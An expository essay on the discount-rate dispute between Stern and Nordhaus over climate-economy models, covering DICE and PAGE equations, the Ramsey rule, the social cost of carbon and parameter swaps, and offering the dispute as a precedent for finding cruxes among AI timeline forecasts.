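# The discount-rate dispute over climate-economy models as a precedent for AI forecasting

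## How a climate-economy model turns future damage into a price today

An integrated assessment model is a set of equations that computes how an economy and another system, such as the climate, affect each other. Since about 1990, economists have used such models to work out how fast the world should cut greenhouse-gas emissions, and their answers have differed considerably. The best-known disagreement came in 2006, when the Stern Review, by Nicholas Stern, then head of the British government's economic service, called for deep, immediate cuts. William Nordhaus of Yale University had worked on the same problem since the early 1990s with his own model, DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), and his results supported modest cuts at first and much sharper ones later.

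Nordhaus (2006) tested where the gap came from in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*. Stern's team had used PAGE, a more elaborate model that outsiders could hardly analyze, so Nordhaus kept DICE and changed one number in it to Stern's value. That number governs how much the welfare of later generations counts today. The change reduced the gap between the two men's carbon prices from a factor of about 18 to a factor of about two. Nordhaus concluded that Stern's near-zero value drove most of the Review's results. He wrote in a footnote that the causes of the remaining gap were impossible to identify because the models differed.

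Two experts disagree, one of them runs both views through the same model, and a single parameter seems to explain the disagreement. How well that explanation holds up matters to climate economists and, more recently, to people who forecast AI.

An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Published timelines differ by decades. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares several. The investor Nathan Benaich predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) for 2027 without defining it. An expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms top-decile experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. According to AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated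 coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. His milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

These are different events, so differences in definition explain some of the spread, but not all of it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and its human authors checked it. The report argues that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values. In other words, they need to know the crux, a question whose answer, if the parties agreed on it, would remove most of their disagreement. A shared model looks like a good way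 to find one, because its users have to write down every assumption and can then vary the assumptions one at a time. Nordhaus did this in 2006, and what he found depends on how his model works.

### Once round the loop

DICE is a small model. Hogan and Wagner (2020), in *Carbon Prices, Preferences, and the Timing of Uncertainty*, count only 20 main equations in the 2013 version, three of them for the entire climate. The 2023 version is larger, but a desktop computer still solves eleven 500-year scenarios in 12 seconds. Its equations, with the numbers filled in, and the figures below come from Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*. The 2006 model had the same basic structure but different numbers.

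The loop begins with output, the total of goods and services that the world produces in a period:

Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) · A · K^0.3 · L^0.7

K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings), L is the labor force, and A is productivity, which rises over time for reasons outside the model. Λ is the share of output spent on cutting emissions, and Ω is the share that climate damage destroys. When both are zero, this is a standard equation from growth economics.

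Each dollar of output releases σ tons of carbon dioxide, and σ falls by about 1.5 percent a year at first as technology improves. Policy can cut emissions further by a fraction μ, the control rate, so industrial emissions equal σ times output times (1 − μ). Land use and other gases add to the total.

Some of the carbon dioxide stays in the air and traps heat, while oceans and land take up the rest. In DICE-2023, each doubling of the concentration adds 3.93 watts of heating per square meter of the Earth's surface, which raises the average temperature by 3.0 °C in the long run. The model splits the warming into two parts, one with a time constant of about four years and another with a time constant of 236 years. A ton of carbon dioxide emitted today therefore goes on doing damage for centuries, and because of this delay, the discount rate strongly affects the price put on that damage today.

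The damage function then turns the temperature rise T (in degrees above the preindustrial level) into a share of output lost:

Ω = 0.003467 · T²

At 3 °C of warming, the loss is 3.12 percent of output. The loss grows with the square of T, so doubling the warming to 6 °C quadruples the loss to about 12.5 percent. Barrage and Nordhaus attach what they call a warning label to the equation because they fitted it to estimates for 1 to 4 °C, and there is little evidence beyond that range. Critics have said much more about this equation. The model then puts Ω back into the first equation, which reduces output and leaves less to consume or invest. The next period therefore starts with slightly less capital, and the calculation repeats.

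### The planner and the welfare sum

To determine how much should be done about future damage, DICE uses an imaginary planner who acts for the whole world. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* lists three uses for income: consumption, investment in capital that will produce more income later, and emissions reduction. In each period the planner chooses a saving rate and a control rate μ, and people consume what is left.

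Reducing emissions costs a share of output equal to

Λ = θ · μ^2.6

where θ is the cost of eliminating emissions altogether, about 11 percent of output in 2020 and, as clean technology gets cheaper, 2.7 percent in 2100. The exponent makes the first cuts very cheap and the last ones expensive. At 2020 prices a 10 percent cut costs around 0.03 percent of output, and a 50 percent cut costs 1.8 percent. It pays the planner to make some cuts at once under almost any assumptions. The argument is about how far up the curve to go, and when.

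The planner settles this by making one number, W, as large as possible:

W = Σ L(t) · U(c(t)) / (1 + ρ)^t

Here c(t) is consumption per person in year t, L(t) is population, and U converts a person's consumption into welfare. The sum runs over all the years in the model. The ρ in the denominator is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. At ρ = 0, a person born in 2150 counts as much as a person alive now. At 1 percent, the value in the 2023 working paper, welfare a century away counts 37 percent as much as the same welfare today.

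The function U has the form

U(c) = c^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

and η, the consumption elasticity, sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer. (At η = 1 the formula breaks down and economists use the logarithm of c in its place.) Compare two people, one with twice the consumption of the other. If η is 1, an extra dollar does the richer person half as much good. At 1.5, the working paper's value, it does 35 percent as much, and at 2 only a quarter. In a growing economy the richer person is usually the one who lives later. So η also bears on how much the present should give up for the future, even though time appears nowhere in the formula.

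### Two things to discount

The two parameters meet in the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who wrote on optimal saving in 1928. Consider a dollar's worth of goods that arrives a year from now. If consumption per person grows at rate g, people will by then be (1 + g) times as rich, and the dollar will add only (1 + g)^−η as much welfare as it would today. That welfare also comes a year late, so it counts for 1/(1 + ρ) of its amount. Multiply the two factors, and for small rates the dollar is worth about 1/(1 + r) today, where

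r = ρ + ηg

This r is the discount rate on goods, and it has the same units as an interest rate. It is easy to confuse with ρ because Nordhaus's 2006 paper uses "social discount rate" for ρ, while other writers use the phrase for r. When Nordhaus objects to a discount rate near zero, he means ρ. Stern's r was about 1.4 percent because his model included economic growth. Someone who thinks it wrong to discount the welfare of future people at all can still discount future goods quite heavily, because they expect the people who receive them to be rich. If the future looks poorer than the present, g is negative, and the same person would value future goods more than present ones.

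Under the rule, very different ethical views can also lead to the same r. In a footnote, Nordhaus works through a case where the return on goods is 5 percent a year, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and population stays constant. Both ρ = 3 percent with η = 1 and ρ = 0 with η = 2.5 fit these figures. Two economists who disagree about whether future generations count equally could therefore arrive at the same carbon price.

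The discount rate r can also change over time. In the working paper, it falls from 4.5 percent in 2020 to 3.4 percent in 2100 as growth slows. The journal version, *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024), adds one correction for uncertainty about growth and another for the riskiness of investments in climate policy.

Small differences in r become large ones through compounding. Suppose that a ton of emissions will cause $1,000 of damage in 100 years. To find its present value, divide by (1 + r)^100. At 1.4 percent the answer is about $249. At 4.1 percent, close to the rate that Hogan and Wagner report Nordhaus as preferring over the years, it is about $18. The first figure is roughly 14 times the second, though nobody has changed the damage or its date by a cent or a day. The ratio itself depends on how far off the damage is:

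| Years until $1,000 of damage | Value today at 1.4% | Value today at 4.1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $757 | $448 | 1.7 |
| 50 | $499 | $134 | 3.7 |
| 100 | $249 | $18 | 14 |
| 200 | $62 | $0.32 | 192 |

The choice between these two rates has little effect on the present value of damage that occurs within twenty years, but for damage two centuries away it matters more than nearly every other factor.

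### The price of one more ton

A real ton of carbon dioxide does its harm in many different years, so the model has to add up a whole stream of losses. The total is the social cost of carbon: the present value of the damage done by one more ton of emissions. In principle the calculation takes two runs. The modeler solves the model once, solves it again with an extra ton of emissions in some year, notes how much consumption falls in each later year, discounts every loss back to the present and sums them. (In practice the software computes the same quantity directly, as the welfare lost per extra ton divided by the welfare gained per extra dollar.)

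The social cost of carbon equals the best carbon price if the planner has chosen the optimal emissions path, since emissions should be cut until avoiding one more ton would cost as much as the harm that ton would do. On any other path the two can differ, as Hogan and Wagner point out. In DICE-2023, the social cost of a ton emitted in 2020 is $50 on the optimal path and $66 if current policies continue. The second figure is higher because the extra ton is added to a warmer world, where the squared damage function is steeper.

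The units have caused confusion because older papers, including Nordhaus's 2006 paper, give prices per ton of carbon, while newer ones give them per ton of carbon dioxide. Burning a ton of carbon produces 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so dividing a price per ton of carbon by 3.67 gives the price per ton of carbon dioxide. Nordhaus's optimal price for 2005, $17.12 per ton of carbon, is $4.66 per ton of carbon dioxide.

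The social cost of carbon depends heavily on the discount rate. When Barrage and Nordhaus hold r constant, their estimate for 2020 is $32 per ton of carbon dioxide at 5 percent, $49 at 4 percent, $87 at 3 percent, $176 at 2 percent and $485 at 1 percent. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* uses a separate model and reports a similar mean, $185, at a near-term rate of 2 percent, though its range is $44 to $413. Barrage and Nordhaus were surprised that estimates from different sources were so close once the discount rate was the same. On this evidence, the discount rate looks very much like the main reason estimates differ.

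### Parameters and structure

The difference between a model's parameters and its structure is a reason for caution. Parameters are the numbers that go into the equations, such as ρ, η or the 0.003467 in the damage function. The structure is the equations themselves, including the assumption that damage depends only on temperature and grows with its square. Barrage and Nordhaus changed a parameter but kept the shape of the curve when they tried a damage coefficient about three times their own, and they got a social cost of $124, compared with $50 in their standard optimal run.

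Some of a model's assumptions lie in the form of its equations rather than in its parameters, and the carbon cycle is an example. A comparison of detailed climate models found that 30 percent of a release of 100 billion tons of carbon remains in the air after a century, but 70 percent of a release of 5,000 billion tons. The land and sea absorb a smaller share as the release grows. Earlier versions of DICE had a linear carbon cycle, in which the share that remains is the same for a release of any size, so no choice of parameters could have matched this finding. Barrage and Nordhaus had to replace the equations, and even the new ones track the full models poorly for the largest release. They write that many simplifications are "buried in the functional forms of models", so a reader who checks only the list of parameters will miss them.

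In 2006 Nordhaus did a parameter swap, which means he reran one party's model with the other party's value for one or more parameters. The disagreement that remains after a swap is the residual, in his case the factor of two. Retellings tend to leave it out; the Cato Institute, for instance, attributes the dispute to the two discount rates, 1.4 percent for Stern and 5.5 percent for Nordhaus, rather than to any differences in the science or the modeling.

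A swap also measures a parameter's importance only within one model's structure. If a model's climate warms slowly and its damage function stays nearly flat for a century, most of the harm falls in the distant rows of the table of present values, and changing the discount rate moves the carbon price enormously. The same change has a much smaller effect in a model where serious harm arrives within a few decades. By choosing the damage function and the climate equations, the modeler also determines, perhaps unintentionally, how much the discount rate appears to matter.

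Similar prices from different models are also weaker evidence than they seem. Hogan and Wagner cite comparisons of the three main models behind the United States government's social cost of carbon. The models' inputs and assumptions differed greatly in places, but their final figures were relatively close. Errors or disagreements in one part of a model can offset those in another, and comparing only the final prices would then show almost no difference.

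## Nordhaus, Cline and Stern: two ways to choose a discount rate, 1991–2006

Economists had been arguing about discounting and the climate for some fifteen years when the Stern Review appeared. Nordhaus argued for modest cuts in a 1991 article, *To Slow or Not to Slow*, and reached much the same conclusion in 1992 with the first version of DICE. He found that a small carbon tax would pay for itself, while rigid limits on emissions or temperature would cost more than they saved. He later called this approach of starting with modest cuts and gradually tightening them a "policy ramp". On this view, money not spent on early cuts can go into productive capital, and a richer world with better technology can then afford the deep cuts.

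William Cline, an economist at a Washington research institute, argued for strong early cuts in *The Economics of Global Warming*, also published in 1992. He projected climate damage over nearly three centuries and gave the welfare of future generations the same weight as that of people alive today. With ρ = 0, η = 1.5 and growth of 1 percent a year, the Ramsey rule gave a discount rate of 1.5 percent. Nordhaus's rate was about 5 percent, with ρ = 3 percent and η = 1. Cline already attributed much of their disagreement to discounting.

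### Prescriptive and descriptive

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, put the question to a group of economists that included Cline. In *Intertemporal Equity, Discounting, and Economic Efficiency*, Arrow, Cline and colleagues (1996) sorted the answers into two approaches. In the prescriptive approach, an economist chooses ρ and η on ethical grounds, adds a forecast of growth, and computes r. In the descriptive approach, the economist takes r from the returns that savers and investors actually accept, then picks values of ρ and η that reproduce it in the same equation.

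The prescriptive approach led to discount rates of around 2 to 3 percent and the descriptive approach to rates of at least 6 percent, according to *Discounting*, part of the IPCC's 2001 assessment.

The group did not settle the matter. Arrow later wrote that his discussions with the other lead authors had been clarifying, "if only by way of disagreement". The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* described the choice as partly a question of values and likely to remain unresolved.

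The two labels are useful but slightly oversimplified. Kelleher, in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, counts five approaches and finds three of them partly compatible. Heal (2008), in *Climate Economics*, argues that nobody can select a discount rate without making ethical judgments; letting the market decide how much to do for people in 2200 is also an ethical judgment.

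### Stern: only extinction counts

Stern took the prescriptive side. The *Stern Review* starts from the principle that any generation that will exist has the same claim on our attention as the present one. Frank Ramsey had likewise called discounting welfare "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and Robert Solow had written in 1974 that society ought to act as if ρ were zero.

Stern accepted one reason to give the welfare of later generations less weight, which is that they may never exist. Suppose that each year there is a small probability ρ that a disaster unrelated to climate policy, such as a meteorite strike, wipes out humanity. Welfare in year t should then be multiplied by the probability that humanity still exists, which is e^(−ρt). The calculation is therefore the same as discounting at the rate ρ.

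If ρ is read as the annual risk of extinction, the Review's choice of 0.1 percent gives humanity a 90.5 percent chance of surviving the next century. At 1 percent the chance is 36.8 percent, and at 1.5 percent it is 22.3 percent. Stern thought that even a risk of almost 10 percent per century seemed high. Ackerman (2007), in *Debating Climate Economics*, a report for Friends of the Earth that mostly sides with Stern, calls the 0.1 percent arbitrary, and Heal would neglect the risk and set ρ to zero. Neither objection supports Nordhaus's case, since a ρ of 1.5 percent is far too high if extinction is the only good reason to discount welfare.

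The Review argued for η = 1 much more briefly, saying that the value agreed with recent empirical estimates and leaving higher values to further work. Quiggin (2006), in *Stern and the critics on discounting*, illustrates the effect of this choice in dollars. Average world income was about $7,000 per person, and under the Review's projections it would be about $100,000 in 2100. At η = 1, one percent of income has the same value whoever receives it, so giving up $70 today is justified if people in 2100 gain at least $1,000. At η = 2, they would have to gain about $14,300.

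For growth, the Review used 1.3 percent a year, the average in PAGE from 2001 to 2200 without climate change. The Ramsey rule then gives

r = 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%

Ackerman points out that the British Treasury's own guidance for appraising public projects also set η at 1, but it used ρ = 1.5 percent and growth of 2 percent, which gives a discount rate of 3.5 percent.

Stern held that a single discount rate is valid only for small changes around a given growth path, and that unchecked warming might change the path itself. His team therefore added up welfare separately along each simulated future, rather than simply discounting the Review's damage estimates at 1.4 percent. That widely quoted figure is the rate the Review's parameters imply for small changes.

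### Nordhaus: climate policy has to compete

By 2007 Nordhaus had settled on ρ = 1.5 percent and η = 2. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he objected that Stern's call for extreme immediate action would not hold under assumptions that fit actual interest and savings rates.

The reasoning is that money spent on preventing climate damage could be invested elsewhere. If ordinary capital earns 5.5 percent a year after inflation, a dollar invested today grows to about $211 in a century. Spending that dollar to prevent $50 of climate damage a century from now would leave future generations about $161 worse off than investing it. The argument holds even for someone who cares about future generations as much as about the living, because it concerns the best way to help them.

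Nordhaus's discount rate is quoted as both 4.1 and 5.5 percent, and both figures are right because they assume different growth rates. With Stern's growth rate, Nordhaus's parameters give 1.5% + 2 × 1.3% = 4.1%. DICE-2007 assumed faster growth, about 2 percent a year over the first decades, which gives 1.5% + 2 × 2.0% = 5.5%. The often-quoted gap between Stern's 1.4 percent and Nordhaus's 5.5 percent therefore reflects different growth forecasts as well as different parameters. Changing ρ, then η, then growth from Stern's values to Nordhaus's adds 1.4, 1.3 and 1.4 percentage points respectively. These contributions depend on the order. If growth changes before η, growth adds only 0.7 points and η adds 2.0.

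Nordhaus and Stern mean different things by ρ. Quiggin explains that in the earlier models Nordhaus wanted η = 1 for technical convenience and an r of at least 4 percent to match market data, so ρ had to make up the difference. When he later doubled η and halved ρ, r hardly moved. The economist Brad DeLong called a ρ of 2 percent unconscionable because a person born in 1960 would then count for twice as much as one born in 1995. Quiggin's account weakens this complaint somewhat, since Nordhaus had not set out to rank people by birth date. The complaint still applies when the planner in DICE uses the fitted ρ to weight people's welfare in recommending a policy.

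The market evidence also has problems. Quiggin puts the historical return on United States government bonds at about 1 percent a year after inflation and the return on shares at about 7 percent. Standard theory, with reasonable values of η, can explain no more than half a percentage point of that gap. Someone who looks at bonds, with yields and growth both between 1 and 2 percent, could conclude that ρ = 0 and η = 1, almost exactly Stern's position, while someone who looks at shares would arrive at Nordhaus's.

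Heal adds that r equals the return on capital only in an economy with perfect foresight, no distorting taxes, and no external effects (harm that people do to others without paying for it). Climate change is an enormous external effect, so the last condition is not met.

Stern replied that market interest rates bear on a different question, how people divide consumption over their own lifetimes, perhaps with their own deaths in mind, and that people not yet born take no part in those markets. He still held this view in 2014, when *Ethics, equity and the economics of climate change paper 2* called the market approach "fatally flawed" in this context.

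That reply addresses the claim that interest rates reveal what the present owes to later generations, but not the argument that the money could do more for them if invested elsewhere. The two men could have disagreed about that argument even if they had agreed entirely about ethics. If a dollar invested elsewhere can become $211 for people a century from now, a project that yields them $50 serves them worse, however much the present generation cares about them. But the comparison assumes that each generation in between leaves the fund alone, and that money can make up for whatever the climate has destroyed. The IPCC's summary had warned in 1996 that such compensation might not be possible.

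### Saving and inequality

Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, accepted Stern's near-zero ρ and attacked η. One of his objections, as Ackerman reports it, was that anyone who took Stern's values seriously would save an implausibly large part of their income. The *Stern Review* had already met a version of the argument from Kenneth Arrow, who used a model in which output is proportional to capital. If capital earns a return R in such a model, the best share of income to save is

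s = (R − ρ) / (ηR)

With R = 4 percent and Stern's parameters, the formula gives a saving rate s of 97.5 percent, far more than any society saves. Arrow proposed raising ρ to about 1 percent, but this does little unless η also rises, because at η = 1 the formula still gives 75 percent.

DeLong replied that the absurd result came from leaving out technical progress. In Arrow's model, incomes grow only because people save. If productivity rises on its own, as in DICE, later generations get richer anyway and each extra machine adds less. With DICE's output equation, which gives capital an exponent of 0.3, and steady growth of 1.3 percent, Stern's parameters imply that people should save just under 30 percent of output in the long run. The Review assumed 20 percent, so the parameters imply more saving than it built in, but not extreme deprivation. The objection depends more on the structure of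 the growth model than on ρ.

Dasgupta's complaint about inequality is harder to dismiss. He thought η should lie between 2 and 4, because a dollar matters much more to the poor than η = 1 allows. Since later generations will probably be richer, stronger concern for equality means doing less for them. With ρ = 0.1 percent and growth of 1.3 percent, an η of 3 gives a discount rate of 4.0 percent. This is within a tenth of a percentage point of Nordhaus's 4.1 percent, even though Dasgupta's reasoning was purely ethical, so the prescriptive approach does not guarantee a low rate.

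Stern answered that anyone who held such values would also have to favor very radical redistribution from rich to poor now. Using Quiggin's incomes, imagine that a government takes $1,000 from people with $100,000 each and gives what is left, after administrative costs and waste, to people with $7,000 each. The transfer is worthwhile if at least $70 arrives when η = 1, or just $5 when η = 2. Few governments behave as though they believed this. Dasgupta could reply that they ought to, and he did hint that Stern cared too little about present poverty. Stern was more willing to consider a higher η than a higher ρ.

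### Five to twenty percent, now and forever

The Review's best-known figure is that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of 5 to 20 percent of consumption per person, "now and forever". Like an annuity, the figure is a constant equivalent, here a percentage that stands in for losses that are small at first and large later.

PAGE produced 1,000 possible futures from 2001 to 2200 for each scenario, each time drawing the uncertain parameters at random. For every future, Stern's team converted consumption per person into welfare, multiplied it by population, discounted it at 0.1 percent a year and added up the years. They then averaged the totals across the 1,000 futures. This average has no natural unit, so they calculated the starting level of consumption that would produce the same welfare if consumption grew steadily at 1.3 percent a year with no risk. This level is called the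 balanced growth equivalent, and the cost of climate change is the percentage by which it falls when climate damage is included. The Review compares this cost to a permanent tax whose proceeds benefit no one, or to the highest insurance premium that society would pay to eliminate the risk.

| Damage included | Loss, baseline climate | Loss, stronger climate feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Market sectors only | 2.1% | 2.5% |
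| Plus risk of catastrophe | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| Plus health and environment | 10.9% | 14.4% |

The 5 percent figure is the baseline case with catastrophes. Stern's team reached the 20 percent figure by adjusting 14.4 percent outside the model. They had no time to give extra weight to losses in poor regions, so they borrowed an estimate from Nordhaus's earlier work that such weighting would raise the cost by a quarter. That brought the figure to 18 percent, and they judged that a proper treatment of risk would raise it to around 20.

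The low figure, a loss of 5 percent "now", is much larger than the average losses projected for this century. In the baseline case with catastrophes, the average loss is 0.2 percent of income in 2060, 0.9 percent in 2100 and 5.3 percent in 2200. The Review assumes that no further damage accumulates after 2200 and that income in every model run then grows at 1.3 percent a year from its 2200 level. A world that is 5.3 percent poorer in 2200 therefore stays 5.3 percent poorer for good. At ρ = 0.1 percent, well over four-fifths of all the welfare in the sum lies after 2200, so the overall average is close to the loss in 2200. Stern regarded the assumption as cautious, since damage would probably go on growing. It also means that the headline figure depends mainly on a period that PAGE did not simulate.

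### The wrinkle

Nordhaus attacked this weight on the far future with a thought experiment. Suppose scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that will reduce consumption by 0.1 percent from 2200 onward, forever. Stern's parameters would justify a one-time payment today of up to 56 percent of a year's world consumption to remove it.

The figure is easy to check. At η = 1, a given percentage loss reduces welfare equally in every year, and only the factor e^(−0.001t) makes later years count for less. The yearly losses from 2200 on, 194 years after the Review, add up to the left side of this equation, and the right side is the welfare lost by giving up a share x of consumption for one year:

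0.001 · e^(−0.194) / 0.001 = 0.82 = −ln(1 − x)

This gives x = 0.56. The wrinkle's small yearly loss adds up over time. At an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity can expect another thousand years, and losing a thousandth of consumption each year for a thousand years amounts to a full year's consumption. With η = 1 and ρ = 0, the sum would be infinite.

The example is weaker evidence against Stern's ρ than it seems, because the absurd result also depends on his η. The justified sacrifice drops to about 0.4 percent of a year's consumption if ρ is raised to 1.5 percent and η stays at 1, and to about 0.5 percent if η is raised to 2 and ρ stays at Stern's 0.1 percent. This is why Nordhaus's 2007 article attributes the result to a near-zero ρ "combined with a specific utility function". A reader who finds the 56 percent unacceptable can keep Stern's equal treatment of generations and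 reject only his η.

In a similar thought experiment, Nordhaus's own values give a result that many people would find as hard to accept as the 56 percent. If the wrinkle were a hundred times larger, people would lose a tenth of their consumption forever from 2200. With ρ = 1.5 percent, η = 2 and growth of 1.3 percent, preventing this would be worth only about 1.7 percent of one year's consumption.

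Stern's team later tested how much their estimate depended on ρ and η. Ackerman reports that raising ρ to 1.5 percent reduced the estimated loss from the 10.9 percent in the table to 3.3 percent, and raising η to 2 reduced it to 3.4 percent. Either change cuts the estimate by more than two-thirds, but the remaining loss still exceeds the 1 percent of output that Stern expected strong emission cuts to cost.

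Arrow made a similar calculation from the Review's figures, using the stronger climate feedbacks and η = 2, and found that the benefits of Stern's program exceeded its costs for any ρ below 8.5 percent, a higher rate than anyone had proposed. But Arrow was comparing the program with doing nothing, whereas Nordhaus wanted the best path of emission cuts. A program can be better than doing nothing and still cut emissions too much too soon.

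## Nordhaus puts Stern's discounting into his own model, 2006–2007

Nordhaus ran his parameter swap twice, for the draft he circulated in November 2006 and for the article he published in September 2007. In between, he revised DICE and changed his own discounting parameters, so the versions start from different prices and leave different residuals. Both give prices per ton of carbon.

### The draft: from $17 to $159

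Nordhaus began with DICE-2006, in which ρ was 3 percent a year, falling slowly to about 1 percent over 300 years, and η was 1. In his first run, the best policy under these values had a carbon price of $17.12 in 2005, $84 in 2050 and $270 in 2100, and emission cuts that grew from 6 percent to 14 and then 25 percent. In the second run he set ρ to 0.1 percent and changed nothing else. The 2005 price rose to $159, compared with Stern's figure of $311, and the best policy cut emissions by half as early as 2015.

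Nordhaus did not need to change η because DICE-2006 already used Stern's value. The second run therefore uses both of Stern's discounting parameters, so the difference between $159 and $311 must come from something else.

How much of the disagreement the swap explains depends on the scale. In dollars, the original gap was $293.88 and the swap closed $141.88 of it, or 48 percent. In ratios, Stern's price was 18.2 times Nordhaus's, and the swap multiplied Nordhaus's price by 9.3, which leaves a factor of 1.96. Logarithms turn these factors into amounts that add up:

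ln(159 / 17.12) / ln(311 / 17.12) = 2.23 / 2.90 = 77%

The logarithmic figure is the better guide to causes, because the dollar figure depends on the order in which the changes are applied. If the unexplained factor of 1.96 were applied first, it would raise the price only from $17.12 to about $33.50 and account for 6 percent of the gap, rather than the 52 percent it accounts for when applied second. But people pay carbon prices in dollars, and the unexplained $152 is almost nine times the price Nordhaus started with.

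In the footnote where he called the causes of the residual impossible to identify, Nordhaus added that results become extremely sensitive to other parameters when ρ is near zero. Two modelers who disagree completely about damage in 2250 can still get almost the same carbon price with ρ at 3 percent, but not with ρ at 0.1 percent. Lowering ρ raises the price directly and also makes the other disagreements matter more.

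Elsewhere in the draft, Nordhaus named several of those disagreements. He thought the Review assumed high damage, strong warming from a given amount of greenhouse gas, catastrophic risks, and rapid growth forever, and that it added an adjustment for inequality between countries. He did not test any of these in DICE. He still concluded that the Review's radical conclusion "does not arise from any new economics, science, or modeling", although his own runs had left a factor of two that might have come from those things.

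### The published version: from $35 to $360

In DICE-2007, ρ was 1.5 percent and η was 2, so Nordhaus now had to change both to match Stern. Doing so raised the carbon price from $35 to $360. He gave Stern's figure as $350, the earlier estimate converted to 2005 prices. This time the residual seems to have disappeared, as the DICE price was 3 percent above Stern's. The draft's true residual was somewhat larger than two, because the draft had compared Stern's number in 2000 prices with DICE results in 2006 prices.

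This match is less impressive when compared with the draft. The second run uses ρ = 0.1 percent and η = 1 in both versions, but it gives $159 in the draft and $360 in the published article. Since the discounting parameters are the same, most of the increase must come from Nordhaus's other revisions to DICE, which happened to bring the price close to Stern's own. Someone who read only the published article could easily conclude that discounting explains the whole dispute, while a reader of the draft would say it explains about three-quarters.

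Nordhaus's $360 and Stern's $350 also measure different things. Nordhaus's figure is the price on the best path of emission cuts, while Stern's is the harm from one more ton if nobody controls emissions.

This mismatch matters more in some models than in others. Hope and Newbery (2007), in *Calculating the Social Cost of Carbon*, found a mean of $43 in PAGE whether or not the world cut emissions. In a world with more carbon dioxide, an extra ton traps less additional heat, but each bit of extra warming does more harm. In their runs, which used conventional discounting, these effects and the timing of the damage roughly canceled out. The *Stern Review* reported a large difference. For a world on its recommended path, it put the cost at $25 to $30 per ton of carbon dioxide, or roughly $92 to $110 per ton of carbon. Nordhaus's $360 is more than three times as high.

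### A near-zero ρ that changes almost nothing

In his third run, Nordhaus kept Stern's ρ of 0.1 percent but raised η until the model again matched observed growth, saving and returns on capital. In the draft, this required an η of 2.25 and gave a carbon price of $19.55, close to the original $17.12. In the published version, η was 3 and the price was $36, a dollar above that version's original price.

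The Ramsey rule explains why. If consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, the three runs of the published version have these discount rates on goods:

- first run: 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%
- second run: 0.1% + 1 × 2% = 2.1%
- third run: 0.1% + 3 × 2% = 6.1%

The third run has a slightly higher rate than the first while growth is fast. The two rates are equal, at 4.3 percent, when growth slows to 1.4 percent, and the third run has the lower rate if growth slows further. These differences largely offset each other over the centuries, so the price is nearly the same in both runs.

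The draft's main claim, that a near-zero ρ drives most of the Review's results, is therefore too strong given its third run. The results depend on both ρ and η, because together they determine the return on capital with which climate policy has to compete.

In DICE the planner applies the same ρ and η to every investment, so the second run also changes the rest of the economy. In the draft, the world's net saving rate almost doubled and current consumption fell by about 14 percent, or $6 trillion a year. Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007) replied for Stern's team in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)*, repeating DeLong's point about technical progress. That point answers this run poorly because DICE already includes such progress.

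Nordhaus also considered using the low ρ for climate policy only and leaving other investment decisions as they are. He thought this was a roundabout way of limiting warming. He wrote that governments trying to stay below a dangerous temperature could adopt that limit directly, which would be cheaper and more open.

### The same change in PAGE

Chris Hope made a similar swap in PAGE, the model he built. In *The social cost of carbon* (2006), he reported that the mean cost of a ton rose from $43 to $365 when he set ρ to 0.1 percent, though Nordhaus's published article cites the result as $364. The $43 comes from runs in which PAGE draws ρ at random from between 1 and 3 percent and η from between 0.5 and 1.5. Hope and Newbery also tried the British Treasury's fixed values and then lowered ρ.

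| Model | Usual ρ and η | Price with usual values | Price with Stern's ρ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2006 | 3% falling to 1%; 1 | $17.12 | $159 | 9.3 |
| DICE-2007 (η also changed) | 1.5%; 2 | $35 | $360 | 10.3 |
| PAGE, Hope | 1–3%; 0.5–1.5 | $43 | $365 | 8.5 |
| PAGE, Hope and Newbery | 1.5%; 1 | $66 | $330 | 5.0 |

In every row the change multiplies the price by at least five, so discounting has a strong effect outside DICE too. Hope and Newbery attributed the difference between their estimates and Stern's $312 "almost entirely" to ρ.

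In the table, PAGE gives a price 2.1 to 2.3 times that of DICE-2006 when ρ is 0.1 percent in both models. This is close to the factor of two that Nordhaus could not explain in his draft, which suggests that the models themselves differed by about that much.

Climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, also had a strong effect. When Hope replaced his range for it with two newly published estimates, the $43 rose to $68 with one and $90 with the other. Hope and Newbery ranked climate sensitivity and ρ as the two strongest influences on the cost of a ton. That ranking partly reflects the ranges they chose, since they let ρ vary only between 1 and 3 percent. If the range had extended down to Stern's 0.1 percent, ρ would probably have had a much stronger influence than climate sensitivity.

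### Who could check the Review's numbers

Nordhaus would have learned more about the residual by running PAGE himself with Stern's settings and then changing them one by one. He wrote that it was "virtually impossible for mortals outside the group that did the modeling" to understand the Review's detailed results. In the published article he added that Stern's team had not made the detailed calculations available. Nordhaus had put the DICE program and its documentation on his website.

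Another critic, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2007), called the connection between PAGE and the Review's conclusions "elusive, frustrating, and ultimately unsatisfactory". His article, *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, came directly after Nordhaus's article of the same title in the same journal.

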